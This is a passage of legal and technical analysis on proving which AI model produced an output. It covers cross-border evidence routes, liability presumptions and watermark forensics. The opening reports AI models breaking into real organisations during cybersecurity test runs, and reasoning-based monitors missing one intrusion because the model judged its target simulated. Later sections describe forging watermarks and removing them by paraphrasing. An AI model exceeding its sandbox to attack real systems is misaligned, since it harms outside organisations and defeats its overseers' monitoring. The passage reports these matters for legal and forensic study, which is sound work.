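In response to OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own test records for similar cases. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began on 23 July and reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three intrusions into real organisations, in six runs. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked one organisation in four of those runs. Of the other two runs, one used Claude Mythos 5 and the other used an internal research model.

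Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the incidents, although the earliest dated from April. Anthropic was still trying to contact the third when it published its findings three days later.

Anthropic traced the intrusions from its own records to the affected organisations. It had started every run itself and knew which model it had used, so it did not have to infer the model from the traces. It did have to establish that a target in a transcript was a real company's system and identify the company. The organisations' own logs could confirm that an intrusion took place at the stated time, but the attribution to Mythos 5 or Opus 4.7 rests on Anthropic's records. Anthropic later published the Mythos 5 transcript, which lets outsiders examine that model's acts but does not independently prove that Mythos 5 wrote it.

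Anthropic later explained that its first search was incomplete because the AI agent it had used to find the relevant transcripts missed a set. Staff discovered the omission in August while assembling files for an independent investigation by METR. The missing transcripts recorded a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after six months, the minimum retention period that the EU's AI Act will require for high-risk systems' logs, the record of this intrusion would have been gone before anyone looked for it.

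The company then widened its search, scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagging 9.2 million for Claude to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity, though less serious ones may exist. Finding the known cases again is a useful test of the method, but it gives less assurance about intrusions that left different traces. A model may also misjudge such records. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, they missed the Mythos 5 intrusion because they classified the target as simulated based on that reasoning.

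Anthropic also retracted the strong claims in its July account about what the models believed. It now considers that it should not have based them only on what the models wrote. It did not change its identification of the models. A provider's records can be good evidence of which model acted but much poorer evidence of why it did so.

### If the provider had kept silent

On 27 June an alert led OpenAI staff to an ExploitGym run that was misusing Artifactory, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. The break-in at Hugging Face came two weeks later. Although OpenAI had the records, it found the connection only after another alert, a search of the preserved files, and a phone call or message that it chose to make.

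If OpenAI had stopped the runs on 19 July and told nobody, Hugging Face would still have had the hostname and the storage account. It could have asked a court to order Organization 1 to hand over the account's access records, which might have led to OpenAI. That might have been enough for a claim against OpenAI, because the company had built the models and was running them, and would probably have faced the claim whichever model had acted. Identifying the model matters more when the provider and the deployer are different companies. If one of OpenAI's customers had used Sol for the attack, the hostname would have led to the customer, and a claim against OpenAI would have required OpenAI's logs.

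Without OpenAI's help, Hugging Face would probably have misidentified the model. Nobody outside OpenAI could have suspected an unannounced prototype or compared its output with the attacker's commands. The obvious candidate would have been GPT-5.6 Sol, the capable model that OpenAI was known to offer. If the attacker had been running an open-weight model on its own machines, as Hugging Face at first thought possible, no provider could have identified the model.

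Besides withholding evidence, a hostile provider could blame an outsider who had broken into its network, which would fit the hostname, or attribute the acts to whichever of its models was least damaging to blame. OpenAI had a commercial reason to prefer that an unreleased prototype had done most of the harm, rather than a product it was selling. Nothing in the published evidence suggests that OpenAI changed which acts it attributed to which model, but it supplied the model names on the transcripts. Hashes held by a third party would expose later relabelling, but not a label that was false from the start.

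If Anthropic had said nothing, the organisations it reached would have had no reason to consult a lawyer or keep their logs, because they had not noticed the intrusions. Even if one of them had discovered the break-in later, the methods might not have suggested an AI model, since Anthropic describes them as basic.

A victim is more likely to trace an intrusion to a particular model if it gives the suspected provider details to search for. Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July did not include the hostname or the account name. If OpenAI had received both when it contacted Hugging Face the next day, it could have checked them against its own systems at once. A hostile provider could use the same details to work out which files to delete. A lawyer who fears that should ask the storage service to preserve the account's records before writing to the provider. The storage service has no obvious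 reason to destroy them.

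## Obtaining evidence held in another country

A company can obey a preservation letter without showing its records to anyone. To read them, the patient's lawyer needs either a legal right to the data or a court that can compel the company to disclose them, and a court's power to compel generally ends at the border. The ways to obtain a record from abroad depend on where it is, whether its holder is a party to the dispute, and whether judges or private arbitrators are hearing the case.

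### What the patient can request without a court

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. In *FT v DW* (2023), a German patient who suspected a dentist of making mistakes asked for a copy of the treatment records, and the dentist wanted payment. The EU's Court of Justice held that the first copy is free, even if the patient wants it for a claim against the dentist.

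The clinic's patient can ask in the same way for the question the staff typed and the answer the assistant displayed. The German firm probably stores these on the clinic's behalf, which would make the clinic responsible for replying, so the patient should write to both. The right covers only information about the patient, which excludes routing rules and version hashes. It may also weaken, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. A defendant would cite that against someone preparing a lawsuit.

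### Requests within the EU

If the patient sues the German firm in Lisbon, the Portuguese court can order the firm to produce its log under Portuguese procedure, without asking anyone in Germany. In *Lippens* (2012), the Court of Justice accepted that a court may summon a party from another member state under its own rules and decide the consequences under those rules if the party fails to appear.

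If the patient sues only the clinic, the firm is not a party to the case, and the Portuguese court needs a German court to compel it to provide evidence. Regulation (EU) 2020/1783 sets out the procedure. The Portuguese judge sends a standard form directly to the German court, which has 90 days to act, applies German law and can use German coercive measures. The Portuguese court may instead collect the evidence in Germany directly, for example by sending an expert to the firm, but only if the firm cooperates voluntarily.

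The regulation applies in every member state except Denmark, and it may reach the European subsidiary of an American provider. According to OpenAI's (2025) policy on requests from police and government agencies, an Irish company serves users in the European Economic Area (EEA) and Switzerland, and a US company serves most others. If the nurse in Portugal had used ChatGPT, a Portuguese court could therefore send its request to Ireland. The Irish company might reply that its American parent stores the logs, and the Irish court would have to decide whether the subsidiary controls them.

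### Letters of request under the Hague Convention

Outside the EU, the main treaty is the Hague Evidence Convention of 1970, which has more than 60 members, including the United States, Germany and Portugal. A judge writes a letter of request describing the case and the evidence sought. The letter goes to a central authority in the other country (in the United States, an office of the Department of Justice), which arranges for a local court to carry it out. That court can compel a company to produce evidence as it would in a domestic case, even if the company is not a party to the lawsuit. A Lisbon court could seek the records of model B, for example, although nobody claims that B caused the harm.

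Many members limit the treaty under Article 23, which lets them refuse letters that seek "pre-trial discovery of documents", the broad exchange of documents common in American lawsuits. Germany refused all such letters until 2022. It now accepts those that identify particular documents and explain why they matter to the outcome. Germany would probably refuse a letter asking for all the German firm's logs from March, but one asking for the entry at 10:05 on 3 March should succeed.

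Whether the convention applies to models C and D depends first on where the hosting company is. China, India, Singapore and South Korea have joined, but Japan has not. If a country joined later, the country sending the letter must also have accepted its accession. The convention does not cover provisional or protective orders, so it can't be used to stop a host from deleting its logs during the months a letter may take to arrive.

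### American discovery for a foreign case

A claimant who wants records from an American company often does not need a letter of request. Under section 1782 of title 28 of the United States Code, a federal court may order anyone who "resides or is found" in its district to give documents or testimony for use in a foreign tribunal. An interested person can apply without the foreign court's permission, and can do so before the foreign lawsuit starts if the claimant reasonably contemplates one.

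In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that the evidence need not be obtainable under the foreign country's own rules. The Court left judges free to refuse and told them to consider whether the company holding the evidence is already a party abroad, whether the foreign tribunal would welcome the help, whether the applicant is evading foreign limits on gathering evidence, and how burdensome the request is. The patient's application is strongest if A's provider is not a defendant in Portugal, because a Portuguese court can itself order a defendant to produce records. The application should ask for the log entry, the version record, the routing decision and the bill for one request, plus testimony from an employee who knows how the provider's logging works. Federal appeals courts in New York and Atlanta have allowed orders for documents stored abroad if a person in the district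 controls them.

Parties to private arbitration can't use Section 1782 to obtain evidence. In *ZF Automotive v. Luxshare* (2022), a Hong Kong company had bought two business units from a Michigan car-parts maker and accused it of hiding problems to raise the price. Their contract provided for arbitration in Munich, and the buyer sought documents in Michigan to use there. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the statute covers only bodies with governmental authority, which private arbitrators lack.

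If the German firm has an arbitration clause with A's provider, the arbitrators can still order the provider, as a party, to produce its logs. But the firm loses access to evidence from companies that are not parties, such as B's provider. It may need that provider's records to show that B did not write the answer and that A did, and it will have to rely on whatever help the courts at the seat of the arbitration can give to get them.

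### Why a civil claimant cannot use the criminal routes

Prosecutors have faster ways to get this evidence. Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation (2023/1543) has let judges and prosecutors in one member state order a service provider active in the EU to hand over data, wherever it is stored, within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 requires US communications and storage companies to comply with a warrant for data they control, even on foreign servers. Only public authorities dealing with crime can use these powers.

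The American Stored Communications Act, which the CLOUD Act amended, can also block civil claimants. It bars the services it covers from giving the contents of communications to private litigants without the consent of the sender or recipient. Courts have not settled whether the Act covers chatbots. The German firm sent the request, so it can remove this objection by consenting to disclosure.

The patient could file a criminal complaint and hope to use what the investigators find. But the e-Evidence Regulation generally allows orders for the content of messages only for crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and Portuguese law punishes negligent injury with at most two. A Portuguese prosecutor could order A's provider to preserve the answer but would need slower forms of international assistance to obtain it. If the patient had died, the maximum sentence would be at least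 three years, and the quicker order for its content would be available.

The forum therefore changes what each side can obtain:

| Record | Patient sues the German firm in Lisbon | German firm arbitrates against A's provider |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own log | Order to the firm as a party | The firm already has it |
| A's logs and version records | Section 1782 or a letter of request | Order to the provider as a party |
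| B's logs, if its provider is American | Section 1782 or a letter of request | Limited help from local courts |
| Host's logs for C and D | Letter of request, if the treaty applies | The firm's contract with the host |
| The nurse's chatbot account | The nurse's own data request | The nurse's cooperation |

### Objections from the company that holds the records

A's provider may object that its logs contain health data. The GDPR permits companies to process such data when they need it for legal claims, and occasionally to send data outside the EU for the same purpose. Under Article 48, a foreign court's order should rest on an international agreement, but companies can still rely on the other grounds for a transfer. In *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023), a dispute over a builder's staff register, the Court of Justice required judges to weigh the interests of the people in the records and to consider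 measures such as replacing their names with pseudonyms. These rules may narrow a request for thousands of conversations, but they are a poor reason to withhold one log entry about a patient who wants the court to see it.

Blocking statutes forbid people to give evidence to foreign courts except through official channels. Violating France's statute can lead to up to six months in prison. China's Data Security Law requires official approval before anyone gives a foreign court data stored in China, so a Chinese host that answers the patient's lawyer directly risks a fine. A letter of request through China's Ministry of Justice avoids that problem. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held that neither the Hague Convention nor the French statute prevents an American court from ordering a party to produce documents located in France, though the judge should weigh the other country's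 interests.

The most serious objection to producing the weights and the watermark key is that they are trade secrets. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying, and anyone with the key may be able to forge or remove the watermark, so A's provider has good reason to keep both from the German firm. A court can address this by limiting who sees them. The US Federal Rules allow protective orders that restrict documents to lawyers and experts, and since April 2025 German courts have been able to classify information as secret in any civil case.

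### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers followed. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to count how often it reproduced their articles, and a federal court in New York has had to decide how many they may see. Its rulings are also a guide for foreign claimants, because discovery under section 1782 follows the same federal rules unless the judge directs otherwise.

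On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ordered OpenAI to keep, and store separately, every output log that it would otherwise delete from then on. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, along with the logs of requests sent by other companies' software. The order did not apply to customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never stores their prompts or answers. If the German firm had such an agreement with A's provider, no court could obtain the text from the provider.

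District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place in June. He thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports.

The order's wording made no exception for users abroad. The exemptions OpenAI listed in June 2025 covered certain business and university customers, and it told Europeans who asked about the GDPR that it had to follow the law. The duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still holds some data from April to September 2025, but it no longer has to keep any conversation from the EEA, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. A Portuguese nurse's deleted chat from June 2025 would have been kept through the summer under the American order, but OpenAI could have erased it by the end of the year.

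The publishers still had to obtain the preserved logs. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, they first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. They later asked for a sample of 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce those 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI (2025) objected that the scale violated the rule that discovery must be proportionate. In January 2026 Stein upheld the order and rejected OpenAI's proposal to search the logs itself and hand over only the relevant chats, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

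In March 2026 Wang ordered two more sets of conversations, of 78 million and 10 million, in a ruling quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that follows AI copyright cases. These conversations dated from before OpenAI installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The experts' reports covered 108 million conversations, the total of the three sets, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). In the first set, of 20 million, OpenAI's expert found 24 passages that matched the publishers' articles word for word.

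The publishers dispute the value of that sample. Filing together as News Plaintiffs (2026), they asked the court in July to penalise OpenAI, alleging that it kept deleting logs after the May order and replaced more than a million of the conversations chosen for the sample because they no longer existed. OpenAI's first delivery, in December 2025, had 19 billion redactions, and Wang called the data "unusable". The publishers also allege that OpenAI told the court it could not search its logs when it had already done so. OpenAI accuses them of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). Wang has already found that the employee OpenAI chose to testify about its data was not properly prepared, and ordered further questioning.

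The publishers want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury that the company deleted billions of logs. Under the federal rules, a judge may tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only after finding that the company meant to deprive the other side of them. Portuguese law is more generous to the victim, since it reverses the burden of proof when a party culpably makes proof impossible. Arbitrators and interstate courts can also draw adverse inferences, which are conclusions against a party that withheld evidence.

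The sanctions motion was still pending in September 2026, when both sides asked Stein to decide central questions without a trial (PPC Land, *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*). He had not ruled by 11 November, when *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that he had accepted 56 briefs from outside groups.

A sample suits the publishers because they want to estimate a rate, but the clinic's patient needs one particular conversation. If a provider held 20 billion conversations, a random sample of 20 million would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of including it. The patient should therefore request that conversation by time and account, which also answers most of OpenAI's objections about privacy and cost.

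### Inspection by a neutral expert

A court can order a company to let the other side inspect the weights and the watermark key instead of handing them over. The New York case shows how inspection can go wrong when the company controls the setup. OpenAI let the publishers' experts search its training data in San Francisco on laptops it supplied. The publishers report nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and in November 2024 OpenAI's engineers erased programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI replies that the publishers had requested the change that caused the erasure, and that they only had to run their searches again.

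German patent courts use a better procedure, which judges in Düsseldorf developed. The court appoints an independent expert to inspect the defendant's equipment. The claimant's lawyers may attend but must keep what they learn secret, even from their client. The expert reports to the court, and the defendant can point out its secrets before the court decides what the claimant may read.

In the clinic's case, such an expert could visit A's provider and check that the hash of the preserved weights matches the version in the log. The expert could also run the provider's watermark test on 100 texts: the disputed answer, 20 new texts the expert generates with A, and 79 that A did not write. If the test misses most of the 20, the software or the key is faulty. The expert should run the test personally, since the provider already knows the disputed text from the lawsuit. The German firm would receive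 the results but not the key.

### Disclosure and presumptions under the Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives injured people another way to obtain evidence. But the 1985 directive, which has no disclosure rules, still covers any assistant the German firm sold before 9 December 2026.

Once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, Article 9 requires the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form. The defendant can also demand evidence from the claimant if it shows a need for it. The patient's medical file, the wrong dose on the screen and a diagnosis of overdose should be enough to obtain the firm's log, its standing instructions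 to the models and the original answer.

If the firm refuses, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the assistant was defective. The same presumption applies if the claimant proves that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. The directive gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes. A tenfold overdose on a triage screen might also qualify, but a subtler error probably would not.

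Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if that kind of damage is typically consistent with the defect, as an overdose is with a wrong dose. The firm can rebut the presumption by showing that its original answer was right and the clinic's staff mistyped it, so a firm with a good log has reason to disclose it. A firm that never logged the answer has nothing to disclose and could argue that the penalty for refusing doesn't apply.

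The patient would then rely on another rule in Article 10. The court must presume a defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows they are likely but, even after disclosure, faces excessive difficulty proving them because of technical or scientific complexity. The recitals, the directive's explanatory introduction, give machine learning as an example of that complexity. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the system works.

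This could change the outcome against A's provider. A 70% probability that A wrote the answer is normally too low for a German judge, but under the complexity rule it might be enough to make the provider prove otherwise, most easily with its own logs. No court has yet decided whether the causal link that a judge may presume includes the fact that A wrote the answer. If it does not, a provider that withholds its logs faces a presumption that A was defective, but the patient must still prove that the answer came from A. If four models are equally likely to have written the answer and there is no other evidence, the probability that A wrote it is 25%, which is not "likely" on any reading.

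Article 9 also binds only defendants. The patient cannot use it against the hosts of C and D without suing them, and the German firm probably cannot use it to recover its money from A's provider, because that claim falls under national law. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission withdrew in 2025, would have filled part of this gap by letting courts order providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence even when they were not defendants, and before a lawsuit if they had refused the victim's request. Without it, the patient has to sue the company that holds the records or use one of the slower cross-border routes.

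## Testing an output for a watermark or signed metadata

If a court gives a neutral expert access to the watermark detector of A's provider, the expert can test the clinic's answer without relying on anyone's logs. The watermark is in the choice of words, so it survives copying and pasting into the patient's file. AI companies also use signed metadata, but this is attached to a file and is lost when only the text is copied.

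### Scoring the clinic's answer

Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the green-list watermark in 2023, and its arithmetic can be done by hand. At each step, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. Before the draw, the watermarking software uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. The lists change at every step, so readers don't notice the watermark, but anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens in a text.

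Text without the mark should contain green tokens only at the rate of chance. The detector measures the excess:

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

T is the number of tokens, G is the number on the green list, and g is the share expected on the list by chance. The numerator is the number of green-list tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the standard deviation, roughly the size of an ordinary chance fluctuation.

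Suppose A uses this watermark with g = 0.5. Chance alone would make about 100 of the answer's 200 tokens green, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. The original answer in the German firm's log has 130 green tokens, so z = 30 / 7.07 = 4.24. Only about 1 in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high. Detectors commonly require a z of 4, which about 1 in 32,000 unmarked texts would reach.

After the staff's edits, the version in the patient's file has 115 green tokens and a z of 2.12, which about 1 in 59 unmarked texts would reach. The detector reports no match, although A wrote most of the words. The expert should therefore test the answer as the assistant displayed it, and use the edited copy only if nothing else survives.

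These odds hold only if each token is separate evidence. If an answer repeats "one tablet twice a day" four times, any tokens in it that are green by chance count four times, so the detector should score a repeated phrase only once.

Changing one token can also weaken the watermark at later positions, because the list at each position depends on the tokens before it. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) gives a formula for the simplest case, in which someone replaces a random share δ of the tokens without knowing the key. If each list depends on h earlier tokens, the excess shrinks to (1 − δ)^(h+1) of its original size. Halving the clinic's excess from 30 to 15 requires changing about 29% of the tokens when h is 1, but only about 13% when h is 4.

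A score below the threshold can still be evidence against A. Suppose the expert generates several hundred answers with A, edits them as heavily as the staff edited this one, and finds that they average 115 green tokens. A count of 115 would then be about nine times as likely if A wrote the answer as if an unmarked model did. The comparison depends on using edited texts. Delbianco and colleagues simulated a detector whose settings allowed it to wrongly exclude 10% of marked texts. When they calibrated it on clean text and then replaced 15% of the tokens in the test texts, it wrongly excluded between 80% and 99.8% of them.

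They recommend three possible verdicts: the evidence supports the presence of a watermark, it does not, or it is inconclusive. In their simulation, after 10% of the tokens in watermarked 200-token texts were changed, the result was inconclusive for about two-thirds of the texts and supported the presence of a watermark for only 24%. Simulated text is simpler than real medical advice, so A's figures may differ. But a provider that always reports yes or no for an edited paragraph is probably overstating its evidence.

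### The tournament in SynthID-Text

Google has used a different watermark, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini products since 2024. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Claude's watermark is a version of it. Raising the scores of green tokens changes how likely the model is to choose each word, whereas SynthID-Text can leave those probabilities unchanged and instead change the source of randomness used to choose the word.

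Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* describes how the watermarking software chooses each word through a tournament. The software combines a key with the last few tokens, typically four, to give every word a pseudo-random score of 0 or 1 for each round. It then draws several candidates from the model's normal probabilities and pairs them off. The word with the higher score in each pair wins, and ties are settled at random.

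Suppose the text so far is "The patient should" and the model draws "receive", "take", "have" and "receive" as candidates for the next word. In the first round "receive" scores 0 while "take" and "have" score 1, so each beats the "receive" it is paired with. In the second round "take" scores 0 and "have" scores 1, so the model writes "have". A real system uses more rounds. The detector recomputes the scores of the words in a text and averages them. Unmarked text averages about 0.5, and marked text averages higher because the winning words tend to have 1s.

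The strength of the mark depends on how much choice the model had. Let C be the probability that two draws produce the same word. If they do, the winner scores 1 half the time. If they produce different words, the winner scores 1 unless both score 0, which is three times in four. The average first-round score is therefore

C × 1/2 + (1 − C) × 3/4 = 1/2 + (1 − C)/4

If "take" and "receive" are the only possible next words and are equally likely, C is 0.5 and the average is 0.625. If the model is 99% sure that the next token is "500", C is about 0.98 and the average is 0.505, which is almost indistinguishable from chance.

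Nearly all of the watermark is in the words around the dose. If a clerk had changed 50 mg to 500 mg, it would have affected about five of the 200 scores, and the rest of A's paragraph would still have matched. The watermark therefore cannot show whether the wrong number came from the model or the staff.

### How often detectors miss a real mark

Outsiders can measure the error rates of the public version of SynthID-Text, but not those of the versions that companies run. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) applied the public version to two open-weight models and set the detection threshold to flag 1% of unmarked texts. The detector found 39% of the marked answers at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. It did little better than chance on computer code, where a model has few choices of wording.

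If A's detector performed like this, an answer written by A would be 39 times as likely to match as one written by an unmarked model. If four models were equally likely to have written the answer, a match would raise the probability for A from 25% to about 93%. A failure to match would lower it only to 17%, so A's provider could not clear itself with a negative result.

The same rates complicate the neutral expert's check on the provider's software. If the expert generates 20 fresh 200-token answers with A, a working detector would miss about 12 of them, so a majority of misses would not prove that the key was wrong. The expert should instead score the 20 answers together as one 4,000-token text, because the detector is unlikely to miss even a faint mark at that length.

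Tamim and Khan reported much worse results in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (July 2026). They generated 30 marked texts with each of three watermarks from the public toolkit MarkLLM: the green-list method, Unigram (a variant that uses one fixed list) and SynthID-Text. Before anyone altered the texts, the detectors missed 21 of the green-list texts (70%), 25 of the Unigram texts (83%) and 24 of the SynthID texts (80%).

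Tamim and Khan then had a small language model paraphrase the texts and kept only the versions that stayed close to the original meaning. Among the runs where the detector had initially found the watermark, paraphrasing removed it in all 100 green-list runs, all 41 Unigram runs and 58 of the 59 SynthID runs. The SynthID detector also flagged 10 of 184 human-written control texts (5.4%), while the other two detectors flagged none of 237. The researchers concluded that these configurations fall short of the standard courts require, and that none satisfies more than two of the five factors US federal judges use to assess expert methods.

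The percentages are based on a small number of source texts. The 100 green-list paraphrases came from only nine texts, the 41 Unigram paraphrases from five and the 59 SynthID paraphrases from six. All the texts were 50 tokens long, a quarter of the length of the clinic's answer. If half the tokens are green by chance, a 50-token text needs 40 green tokens (80%) to reach a z of 4, while a 200-token text needs 129 (65%). The detector returned "uncertain" for all 24 SynthID texts that it missed and declared none of them unmarked. Tamim and Khan tested a public implementation with their own choice of model and threshold, so their figures do not apply to Gemini or Claude.

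The false positives matter more. The controls were no longer purely human writing because they had also been through the paraphrasing model, but that model did not add the mark, so the matches were still errors. If A's detector found 39% of marked answers but also matched 5.4% of unmarked ones, a match would raise the probability that the answer came from A to only about 71%, barely above the 70% that would very probably fail to convince a German judge. The 5.4% comes from ten errors in 184 texts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 10%. A detector that a company has tuned for a lower error rate should do better, but the company would have to show that with its own test records.

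Their opening scenario is less persuasive. A prosecutor presents a watermarked text, the defence lawyer paraphrases it, and the mark disappears. This should not trouble a judge who has a hash of the original, because the possibility of removing a mark does not explain how it got there. Paraphrasing matters when the mark is missing, because the patient can then argue that A might have written the answer and that paraphrasing removed the mark.

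*Watermark under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment that separates the effect of editing from the effect of short texts. The researchers built a test platform called WaterPark and compared ten watermarks, also at a 1% false positive rate. Their SynthID-Text detector found the watermark in 99.8% of unaltered texts, far above the 39% that Nemecek and colleagues measured, probably because the two groups used different models, texts and settings.

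| Text tested for a SynthID-Text mark | Share found | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, 50 tokens | 20% | Tamim and Khan |
| Unaltered, 200 tokens | 39% | Nemecek and colleagues |
| Unaltered | 99.8% | Liang and colleagues |
| Light paraphrase | 65.4% | Liang and colleagues |
| Heavier paraphrase | 49.8% | Liang and colleagues |
| Translated into French and back | 23.2% | Liang and colleagues |
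| Marked text making up 10% of a longer document | 3.9% | Liang and colleagues |

Green-list watermarks gave similar results in the same experiment. The detector found 99.3% of unaltered texts and 48.5% after the heavier paraphrase. When the researchers had ChatGPT paraphrase texts whose marks they had already detected, the detection rate fell below 30% for every method. The loss also depends on the detector. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports that after one paraphrase, an ordinary z-score detector found 42% of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate, and a newer detector found 84%.

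Two rows of the table apply to the clinic. If A answered in English and the German firm's software translated the answer into Portuguese, the translation probably removed the watermark. If the staff pasted the answer into a long patient record, the expert should cut out the passage and test it alone, since the rest of the record would dilute the watermark.

### Marks that A did not put there

The odds of 1 in 90,000 apply to unmarked text that scores high by chance, not to text onto which someone has copied a watermark. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich used models' public interfaces to learn enough about several watermarks to forge them on human-written text. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* reports that they succeeded over 80% of the time, at a cost of under $50. The attack predates Claude's watermark, so that figure does not measure how hard Claude's would be to forge.

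The German firm's motive for blaming A also gives it a motive to forge A's watermark. A lower false positive rate does not protect A's provider against this, because a successful forgery is designed to score high on the test. The provider's better defence is to look for a record of the answer in its own logs. The firm can answer an accusation of forgery if it sent the final hash of its hash-chained log to an outsider on the evening of 3 March, since that would show the text existed before anyone had a reason to forge the watermark.

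Companies sometimes train a new model on another model's output, a process called distillation, and the new model may pick up some of the watermark's pattern. Tamim and Khan warn that a detected mark might therefore come from the suspected model, from a model trained on its output, or from a forger. They also cite research in which the traces disappeared during training, so whether a model inherited a mark needs to be tested.

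Suppose D's maker trained it on A's answers. The expert can download D, have it answer several hundred medical questions and run the answers through A's detector. If they score no higher than chance, an inherited watermark is unlikely to explain the clinic's result. If their average is clearly higher, a match alone can't show whether A or D wrote the output, and the expert has to report how much higher A's own answers score. The expert should test the copy of D that the hosting company ran, if it is available.

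### What a match proves by the provider's own account

A genuine mark does not prove that A made the mistake. Anthropic states that its test can show only that Claude was likely involved with a text at some point, and cannot distinguish writing from heavy editing. A translation by Claude carries the mark, because Claude chooses every word. If C wrote the clinic's answer in English and the assistant used A to translate it into Portuguese, the answer would carry A's mark even though the overdose came from C.

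Anthropic also states that the mark contains nothing about the user, organisation or conversation, so a match with a similar watermark would not distinguish the German firm's request from the nurse's. The match would not identify the version either, because Anthropic describes the result as a likelihood that Claude was involved, not which Claude model, so the version record in the log is still necessary.

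Nemecek and colleagues point out that a provider could give each customer a separate watermark key, then identify the customer by finding the key that matches. Nobody outside the provider could tell that it was doing so. The patient's lawyer should ask A's provider how it assigns keys. If each customer has its own key, the watermark would also support the link to the German firm.

A missing mark proves little about whether a model produced a text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says a mark may be missing because the passage is short, was heavily edited or translated, or was generated before the company marked that model. It also says that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 may not reliably carry the mark if the customer changes certain settings, including the temperature. A firm that sells a medical tool might well lower the temperature to make the answers more predictable,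 so the expert has to know the settings before drawing conclusions from a missing mark.

### When the provider holds the key

A provider that is a party to the lawsuit controls the key, the threshold and access to the test. Nemecek and colleagues argue that anyone wrongly implicated by a match can challenge it only with tools belonging to the company that produced the result. In the clinic's case, A's provider benefits from a negative result and can choose a threshold that makes one more likely.

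Anthropic's detector was still in private preview in November 2026. The company offers it to regulators, law enforcement, journalists, researchers and some others, and to businesses that must check their own Claude outputs under the AI Act. Its examples of eligible users do not include injured people or their lawyers. If A's provider had the same policy, the German firm might be able to run the test before trial, but the patient could not.

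A party with private access can also test many versions of a text and show the court only the one that matches. At a 1% false positive rate, ten independent tests of unmarked texts would give at least one match nearly 10% of the time. Trying ten different keys on the same text would have a similar effect. The court should ask for the detector's record of every query about the answer, and the expert should fix the text, the key and the threshold before seeing any score.

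The provider should also disclose the score, the key it used on 3 March, and its error rates for edited Portuguese text of about 200 tokens. A result of "no watermark" could mean a score of 0.1 or 3.9. Google's SynthID-Text design includes a classifier trained on examples to estimate the probability that a text is watermarked. *TextSeal* (2026) rejects that classifier because the classifier cannot guarantee a false positive rate, which the paper describes as essential for legal use. The expert can instead ask the provider for a z-score based on the average tournament score.

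Some researchers have designed watermarks that anyone can verify with a public key, but that can't be forged with that key. If A's provider used one, the patient's expert could run the test without the provider's help. Claude's watermark does not work this way.

### Checking signed metadata

Signed metadata already works with public keys. Suppose the assistant also displayed a PNG dosing chart that A had generated. When Claude makes a PNG, JPG or SVG file, Anthropic attaches a signed note in the C2PA format, an open standard that camera manufacturers and photo-editing software also use.

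The signing software computes a hash of the image and writes a note containing the hash and the name of the tool that made or edited the file. It signs the note with a private key that only the company holds. An organisation that has checked the company's identity signs a certificate linking the matching public key to the company. To verify the image, the expert's program recomputes the hash, uses the public key to check the signature, and then checks the certificate.

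If someone changed the dose on the chart, the chart would no longer match the hash in the note. If someone rewrote the note to match the altered chart, the signature check would fail, because the forger does not have the private key. The patient's expert can run these checks with free software, without asking A's provider for anything.

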